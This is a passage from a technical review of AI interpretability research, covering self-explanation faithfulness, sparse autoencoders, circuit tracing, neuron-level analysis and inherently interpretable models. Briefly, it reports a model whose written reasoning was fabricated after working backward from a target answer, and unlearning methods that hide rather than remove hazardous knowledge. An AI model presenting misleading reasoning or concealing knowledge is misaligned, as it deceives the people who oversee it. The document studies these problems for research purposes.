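The range of model sizes tested accounts for other differences in the results. Studies that include very small language models tend to find that explanations improve with size, and some of that improvement may come from basic competence. Siegel and colleagues report that some of their smallest models did worse than random guessing because they couldn't follow the required answer format, and such models are unlikely to explain themselves well. Adding parameters seems to matter less once a model can write a coherent explanation, as the results for Gemma 3 and the proprietary models suggest.

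The hardest problem is that larger models are usually also more capable. In Siegel and colleagues' data, accuracy rises with size within each family, so the trend can't show which of the two improves the explanations. To separate them, researchers need models of different sizes that perform equally well, or models of the same size that perform differently.

Two of the image experiments come close to the first design. The four networks in He and colleagues' study were all between 94.5% and 95.2% accurate, although the largest had ten times as many parameters as the smallest. In Cedro and Chlebus's study, nearly all the networks classified the COVID-19 X-rays and the pets almost perfectly. Greater size without greater capability had no consistent effect on explanations in either experiment. The comparisons are imperfect because He and colleagues' networks also differed in design, and both experiments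 tested attributions rather than self-explanations.

The best evidence on self-explanations comes from models of similar or equal size. Mayne and colleagues followed one model family, Olmo 3, through post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Its explanations seemed to become more faithful during this stage, although the number of parameters stayed the same. Young mentions an earlier hint experiment in which DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, acknowledged hints 39% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which is almost the same size, reached 89.9% in Young's own test, though the two experiments may have classified the reasoning differently.

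These comparisons suggest that training has more influence than size on whether a capable model explains itself faithfully. They don't isolate capability, because post-training also teaches a model how to write explanations that people like. A cleaner experiment would give models of several sizes the same training, test them on tasks they perform equally well, and include questions where the model has an incentive to hide the true reason for its answer.

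## Explanations read from inside large networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal steps directly, which input-output methods can't do. They look for parts with a recognizable role, trace how those parts affect one another, and change a part to check whether the output changes as they predicted.

This would distinguish the bank that calculates the loan score from the one that looks it up in a table. If an engineer finds where the first bank's computer stores the product $IH$ and sets that value to 0, the score of an applicant with both advantages falls from 1.0 to 0.6. The second bank's computer never calculates $IH$, so it has no such value to change. In a language model, the equivalent of $IH$ is hard to find among billions of unlabeled numbers.

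### Neurons

Most language models are transformers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which its layers update in turn. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately. An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, called its activation, from the stream, then adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by that activation, back to the stream.

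The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. This often failed in early work. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have usually explained them by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

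A network with two neurons can represent three concepts this way. Suppose it represents cats, cars and boats as three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_{\text{cat}} = (1,\ 0) \qquad d_{\text{car}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad d_{\text{boat}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A picture of a car gives the two neurons activations of −0.5 and 0.87. Neither neuron represents a single concept, but a later layer can recover all three concepts. To check for a cat, it multiplies the activations by the numbers in $d_{\text{cat}}$ and adds the results. The sum is 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a boat, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. The scheme works less well when concepts occur together. A picture of a car and a boat gives activations of −1 and 0, and the checks for a car and for a boat each return 0.5 instead of 1.

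### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers need to find these directions without knowing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that they train for this purpose. It rewrites the first network's activations $x$ as a longer list of numbers $z$, called features, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

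Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make this loss small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$. The second is a penalty on active features, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. (The directions in $W_{\text{dec}}$ need a fixed length, or training could shrink every $z_i$ at no cost.)

The two-neuron example shows why the penalty matters. The three directions add up to zero, so the activations for a cat, (1, 0), can be written as either one unit of "cat" or two units of "cat" plus one each of "car" and "boat". Both descriptions rebuild $x$ perfectly. The features sum to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the penalty favors the first, the one that makes sense to people.

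*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a TopK autoencoder to a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. This variant keeps the $k$ largest features for each input and sets the rest to zero, rather than using a sparsity penalty.

After training, people or language models label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. The labels are guesses, and the features may not match the concepts a person would choose. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a general feature can stop activating on cases that more specific features cover, leaving a feature such as "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

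### Tracing a circuit

A list of features doesn't show how the network gets from one to the next. A circuit is a set of internal parts and connections that together produce some behavior. Ameisen and colleagues developed a method for tracing circuits in language models.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input activations, while a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model" that people can interpret more easily. With the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer language model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded cases where the original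 predicted the wrong token or was more than 80% confident.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers then add a correction wherever the transcoder was wrong and keep the attention layers reading from the same tokens as in the original network. The outputs match exactly, but only because of the corrections, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right.

Next, they draw a graph of how the active features affect one another. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

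$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the slope of $t$'s input with respect to $a_s$. This is the "gradient times input" formula from the loan example, applied to internal features. In that example the formula counted the interaction twice. Here, holding the attention patterns fixed makes each feature's input an exact sum of its incoming connections, before the feature's own threshold is applied to it.

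The full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential parts. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes (the features and other points that connections join) and explains about 20% less of the behavior. People then group features with similar meanings by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

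Input-output methods can't easily show whether a model first identifies the state a city is in or has memorized the state capital for each city. LIME or SHAP would probably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital" in either case. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the answer to "Sacramento", but a model that had memorized the capitals would make the same change.

The graph showed features for "Dallas" activating features for "Texas". The "Texas" features combined with features for "say a capital" to activate features for "say Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which operated alongside the two-step route.

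Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led to completions that were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features found with the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". If the answer had come only from a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state features would not have changed the answer in this way.

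The method can also check a model's explanations of its own reasoning. In another case, the model's written reasoning contained an intermediate result that looked like a step toward the answer, but the graph indicated that the model had worked backward from a target answer to find that result.

Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They describe their published examples as successes, but say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic adds that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for short prompts.

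### What the traces miss

Some of the method's failures have known causes. It holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why the model read from one token and not another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph showed that it chose "B" because "B" labeled the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. The graphs also leave out inactive features, much as the attribution methods discussed earlier failed to register a missing watermark. This matters because some of the model's wrong answers seem to depend on a "can't answer" feature that another feature has switched off.

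A feature's label can be wrong even when the feature is simple. Ameisen and colleagues checked features for addition against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few other subjects allow such a complete check, so similar mistakes about other features, such as those for refusing harmful requests, would be harder to notice.

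The interventions are the strongest part of the evidence, but they are fairly coarse. Researchers usually change a group of features at once, often setting them to a negative multiple of their original activation, and report the layer where the effect is largest. These settings may never occur in normal use, and the same objection applies to removal tests that grey out most of a photograph. In a broader check, the graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of switching off the first. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but much worse over many layers.

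Circuit tracing therefore gives evidence about how a model produces its output, which LIME and SHAP can't provide. But it still explains a large model through a simplified substitute, so Rudin's objection to explanations that are wrong in unknown places also applies to it.

### Neuron explanations and model size

Early results suggested that internal explanations get worse as models grow. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) tested an automated method in which GPT-4 described what activated each neuron in a smaller model, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations. Most of the predictions were poor, and the method worked less well on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to describe.

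The same year, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel published *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people some images that strongly activated part of an image network and others that weakly activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across the nine networks tested, neither a larger network nor a larger training set made the task easier. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

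In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata revised his view of these early failures, arguing that ordinary design problems and weak tools had made neurons look more tangled than they are. When he first studied InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% were. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

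Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. Roughly another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The results were similar for models with up to trillions of parameters. In the 2023 project, only 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

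These percentages are not directly comparable, because they describe different models and rest on different standards. Cammarata calls the language model figures preliminary and says they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include. The essay also relies heavily on Cammarata's judgment of what is legible, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues collected over 130,000 responses from other people.

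The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more formal tests. AI agents described neurons in one model with 35 billion parameters. Given only a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, since even a vague description of a neuron that responds to Colorado would rule out most of it.

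*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers a reason why neurons can seem to mix unrelated concepts more than they do. Researchers have usually judged a neuron by what activates it, but Shone and Dunlap looked at what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes "John" more likely. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron that adds one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others.

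In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on cities, states and capitals using neurons instead of transcoder features. They too found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step and could change the answer. Because the two methods divide the network differently, their agreement makes it less likely that the step is an artifact of the transcoder.

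Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but thinks that having it everywhere would create too much interference. If so, people could understand every neuron and still find it hard to interpret the residual stream that connects them.

### More parts to explain

A larger model may have more neurons or features to explain, even if each one stays legible. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) found that larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active features was held constant.

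Ameisen and colleagues' results suggest the same. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, but its error was 21.7%. The two models differ in more than size, so this is weaker evidence than Gao and colleagues' comparison.

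The most direct measurement for neurons comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026). The group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, it kept only the most strongly activated neurons on each token and measured how many the model needed to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues had reported that rise after switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations.

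In all four families of standard models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose about twentyfold while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The parameter growth below is based on the models' nominal sizes.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
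| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These figures support a weaker version of Sarkar's argument. A full account of one prediction gets longer as models grow, but more slowly than the number of parameters. The test may also exaggerate this increase in length. Larger models usually have lower prediction error, so a 2.9% rise in error is smaller in absolute terms, which makes the test stricter for them.

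But 14,000 neurons are already too many for a human reader, so even with the smallest of these models, people need an explanation of something narrower than a complete account of one token. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. The length of such an explanation depends on the behavior, and nobody has shown that it has to grow with the model.

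Larger models may make some explanations simpler. Lindsey and colleagues found that features which respond to the same concept in several languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. An explanation can use one such feature instead of describing each language separately.

### Features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders face a problem similar to the one that randomization tests revealed for saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters. Automated scores of the features' interpretability were similar for random and trained transformers.

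Even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, the word "Dallas" produces a different pattern of activations from the word "carrot", so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Dallas". A readable feature may therefore reflect the structure of the text and have no role in anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with random networks and measuring how abstract the features are, since a feature for a single word is less impressive than one for a concept that many words can express. They don't conclude that autoencoders are useless. Interventions also give some protection, because swapping "Texas" for "California" in a random network would not produce "Sacramento" when the network has not learned any capitals. The result weakens claims based only on readable labels much more than it weakens claims about circuits that researchers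 have tested by changing the model's output.

### The work of finding a circuit

The smallest circuit that reproduces a behavior can be very hard to find. A network with only 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ subsets of neurons, too many to try. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that, under standard assumptions, many versions of the problem have no efficient solution. Several stay hard even when the network or the circuit is small in some respect, or when an approximate answer is enough.

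Mechanistic interpretability therefore doesn't avoid the computational limits that Barceló and colleagues found for questions about inputs and outputs. But its limits are also worst-case results, and Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some less ambitious tasks are manageable. One is to find a working circuit with at least one neuron whose removal would break it. A program can put the neurons in any order and remove them from the end. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about seven tests for 100 neurons. The circuit may still contain neurons that do nothing useful.

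In practice, researchers use shortcuts, such as the slopes in circuit tracing, or train networks to have simple circuits from the start. The shortcuts are fast but don't guarantee the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Such guarantees can make a circuit more trustworthy, but the worst cases remain hard.

### Several circuits for one network

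Even an exhaustive search may find more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

One way to build XOR from simpler logical steps is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and return 1 if either holds. To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers copy an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. They then check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

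Méloux and colleagues found different algorithms that passed this test perfectly in the same network, and each algorithm could be matched to several sets of neurons. When they searched for circuits first, they found many that reproduced the network's outputs without error, and each had more than one valid interpretation. Attribution methods disagree partly because they address different questions, but these explanations conflicted even though the question and the standard were the same.

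It is unclear how far this extends to large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there was little opportunity to rule out explanations by testing. A language model allows far more tests but also contains far more candidate circuits. Some explanations that appear to conflict may also describe mechanisms that operate side by side, as the two routes from Dallas to Austin did.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. Researchers could adopt stricter criteria, require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, or give up on finding a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the model. A circuit that meets this last standard could be useful to an engineer even if another circuit would have done as well, but it would be wrong to present it as the one explanation of how the model works.

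By that practical standard, individual neurons have had some success. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to steer models about as well as methods that need extra training do, though the neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. They also tested methods of "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of these methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A model that is hiding knowledge can give the same wrong answers on a test as one that has forgotten it, but it could still reveal the knowledge later.

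## Models trained to be understandable

Most of the methods described so far explain models that developers trained only to perform well. Some researchers think this training makes the models hard to explain, so they build inherently interpretable models, whose computation people can follow without a separate explanation method. If developers can make such models large and capable, any decline in explanation quality comes from how they train models and is avoidable. The usual objection is that interpretable models will be less accurate.

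### Where the trade-off came from

People often illustrate this objection with a downward-sloping chart. A familiar one comes from the explainable AI program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented the program to prospective bidders in August 2016. A chart in slides by Gunning plots learning performance against explainability. Such charts usually put deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. The explainability axis is marked "notional", so the chart does not plot measurements. The chart also contrasts "Today" with "Tomorrow", because DARPA wanted models that were more explainable and still performed well.

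The statistician Leo Breiman described a similar conflict in 2001. He thought the most accurate models were usually complicated, so anyone who wanted a simple one had to give up some accuracy. He noticed, too, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that these two observations generally don't hold for the same problem, because if a great many models are accurate, some of them are probably simple.

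Rudin, who recommends interpretable models for bail and parole decisions, thinks they could also replace black boxes in healthcare and computer vision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly advises that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should always aim for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and use a black box only if they have to, which may never happen. The paper counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret, so even a short secret formula can be one. It also says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, the popularity of black boxes is weak evidence that they are more accurate.

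### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Suppose a bank approves everyone whose income is above some threshold, and any threshold between \$41,300 and \$44,700 predicts repayment about equally well. The bank can then choose \$42,000, \$43,000 or \$44,000, which are simpler than \$42,817 and almost as accurate. If only thresholds between \$41,300 and \$41,700 worked, the bank would have no multiple of \$1,000 to choose.

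The general argument replaces thresholds with whole models. Let $L(f)$ be the error of a model $f$, and let $f^*$ be the best model in some large family $\mathcal{F}$. The Rashomon set contains every model that is almost as good:

$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \leq L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$ of it. In the bank's case $\delta$ is \$500, since every threshold is within \$500 of a multiple of \$1,000. The paper then counts how many separate balls of radius $\delta$ fit inside the Rashomon set. Each ball must contain a simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as balls. The bank's \$3,400 range fits three separate intervals of \$1,000, so it contains at least three round thresholds.

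According to the 2025 paper on Breiman, noise in the world causes the Rashomon effect. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one loses a job. No model can predict the job loss from the records, so many models end up with nearly the same unavoidable error. Bail and lending decisions depend on uncertain outcomes like these, so Rudin's advice may be most practical in these areas, where she considers it most important.

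The argument fails if the Rashomon set is small or if the simple models are too far from the complex ones. Both happen with the earlier function that checks whether an odd number of switches are on. Many networks could compute this function, but they count as one model here because they all give the same outputs. If "simple" means a weighted sum of the switches, the best simple model is hardly better than random guessing, though a perfect one exists if any rule that fits in a sentence counts as simple. The conclusion therefore depends on what people count as simple, and a simple formula may still be hard for a person to follow.

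*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) notes that finding a simple model can be harder than proving that one exists. Evidence of a large Rashomon set suggests in advance that the search is worthwhile. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes an easy way to get this evidence: train several very different kinds of model and compare their accuracy. Similar accuracy tends to go with a large Rashomon set.

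Salih and colleagues' four heart-attack models pass this test because they were about equally accurate. Equal accuracy is only a hint, since different kinds of model can also be equally inaccurate. On the switches, for example, all of them might score 50%. With a table of ten features, a developer can find out by training a short decision tree and comparing its accuracy with that of the other models.

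A short decision tree is not a realistic option for photographs or text. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes image networks with a readable structure, including some that classify a picture by comparing it with known cases, and reports that they were as accurate as unconstrained networks. These networks are still large, but restricting how they compute made them interpretable. Researchers have since tried the same with language models.

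### Language models with most weights set to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every number in the residual stream, so training can easily spread one concept over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections while training small language models on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

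To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a search procedure looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still perform the task to a fixed standard. The procedure switched off neurons and other components by freezing each at its average activation, with a penalty for every component kept. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect its components.

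On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar prediction error. Performance on the tasks collapsed when Gao and colleagues switched off the circuit and left the rest of the model running, which showed that the circuits were also necessary.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early layer computes two numbers for the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

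Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The model marks each open bracket, averages these marks over the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold between the two works. But two open brackets among 50 tokens average only 0.04, which is below that threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar capability.

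This is good evidence that it helps to understand a model's mechanism as well as its behavior. Attribution scores for short lists could show that the brackets matter, but not that the model averages over the whole text, which is why it fails on longer lists. Someone could also have found the failure by testing long lists, but the circuit gave a reason to test them.

Gao and colleagues analyzed only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. Even the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task. They acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for human understanding, and that freezing parts at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

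*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### What sparsity costs and how size changes it

Gao and colleagues found a trade-off between capability and interpretability when the total number of weights was fixed. Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. When they made the model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. A larger model can spread the same number of connections across more neurons, so each neuron has fewer.

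If complexity means total parameters, this result is the opposite of what Sarkar's argument implies. It is less surprising if complexity means the length of a full description of the network, because that description has to list only the nonzero weights and their positions, and doubling the total number of weights adds just one bit to each position. By this measure, the larger models were hardly more complex, even though they had many more parameters.

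Gao and colleagues found it difficult to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so their experiment doesn't show that a model can keep gaining nonzero weights and stay readable. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar capability, and the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient. Their more realistic goal is a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

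The researchers also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. This approach avoids most of the loss in capability, but like circuit tracing, it explains a model by studying a substitute.

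### A language model with a layer of concepts

The company Guide Labs took a less drastic approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company left most of the transformer as it was and added a layer of concepts just before the output.

Training such a layer requires text labeled with concepts. The team had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 named concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the whole training set. In a small study, people rated how well different names for a concept fitted the words associated with it. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

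For each token, the concept layer splits the transformer's final list of numbers, $h$, into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of the directions for the named concepts, and $\hat{u}$ is the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The model then scores each possible token $y$ by multiplying $h$ by a fixed list of weights $W_y$, so the score splits in the same way:

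$$\text{score}(y) = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose the token "Austin" has a score of 6, with 2.5 from a named concept for Texas, 3 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Deleting the Texas concept from the sum, with the other parts unchanged, lowers the score by exactly 2.5.

Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the three parts would add up exactly to $h$ even if the concepts were meaningless. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large residual would make the split "practically vacuous". Whether the split is informative depends on training, which rewards the model for detecting the labeled concepts, capturing the rest of $h$ with unnamed ones, and keeping the two groups independent. Training also randomly switches off the residual so that the model relies on it less. In the finished model, each prediction uses at most 32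 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

Steerling-8B also addresses the problem that deleting words creates inputs unlike any the model was trained on. As a diffusion language model, it is trained to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next token. Hidden tokens are therefore normal inputs for it, and Madsen and colleagues use them as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

One of their smaller experiments supports the idea that training matters more than size. Early in training a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, they gave the output layer the correct concept labels in place of the model's own predictions. They kept doing this half the time in one version and phased it out in another. A language model then rated how well the words each concept promoted matched the concept's name. The first version scored about 3.7 out of 5 and the second about 2.6, although the two performed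 equally well on language tasks.

### Whether the concepts improve with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model, each with and without the concept layer, at sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports that the interpretable models improved with size at the same rate as their counterparts.

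The fitted slopes were steeper with the layer. Ten times as much computation lowered the prediction error of standard next-token models by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures were about 11% and 15%. Taken literally, this would mean that the layer harms prediction less as models grow. Madsen and colleagues offer the more modest explanation that the concept layer hindered the smallest models. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

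They describe the work as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but models with and without the layer can be compared directly only over a factor of ten. The models without it used up to $10^{20}$ operations, and those with it used at least $10^{19}$. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ and has no counterpart without the layer. The small models predicted its error fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72, which makes a sudden penalty at larger sizes less likely but doesn't show how an ordinary version would have performed.

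All four measures of interpretability improved with more computation in both types of model. The table compares Steerling-8B with predictions from computation alone, based on the smaller diffusion models.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
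| Share of each prediction that comes from concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

These results contradict the claim that larger models must be harder to explain, but the developers chose the measures. Training directly rewards the first two and encourages the third by penalizing whatever the concepts fail to capture. Larger models generally get better at what developers train them to do, so improvement on these three measures is not very surprising. The match with concept names is more informative, because the scaling runs didn't train for it.

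The forecasts are less reliable than they appear in the table. When Madsen and colleagues predicted the overlap from the number of parameters and the amount of training text separately, the forecast was 0.62, so the actual 1.55 was worse than predicted rather than better. The overlap rose to 2.86 after they trained the model to follow instructions.

### Performance against comparable models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks, which include general knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

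| Model | Training computation relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16× | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B beat two of the six other models and came within about 10% of the average for all six. The closest comparison is LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, which used about twice the computation and scored 10 points higher. Some of this gap may come from training. Madsen and colleagues say that their data contained too little mathematics and code at first, and that they hid too many tokens late in training, which hurt general knowledge. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from these problems and how much from the concept layer. It is also weak evidence about the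 most capable models, since the other six are small models from 2023 to 2025.

### What the concept layer leaves unexplained

The share of 0.876 counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts that people defined in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) shows that some unnamed concepts are understandable, such as British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. But people had to work out these meanings after training, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Named concepts can also contain information beyond their labels. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

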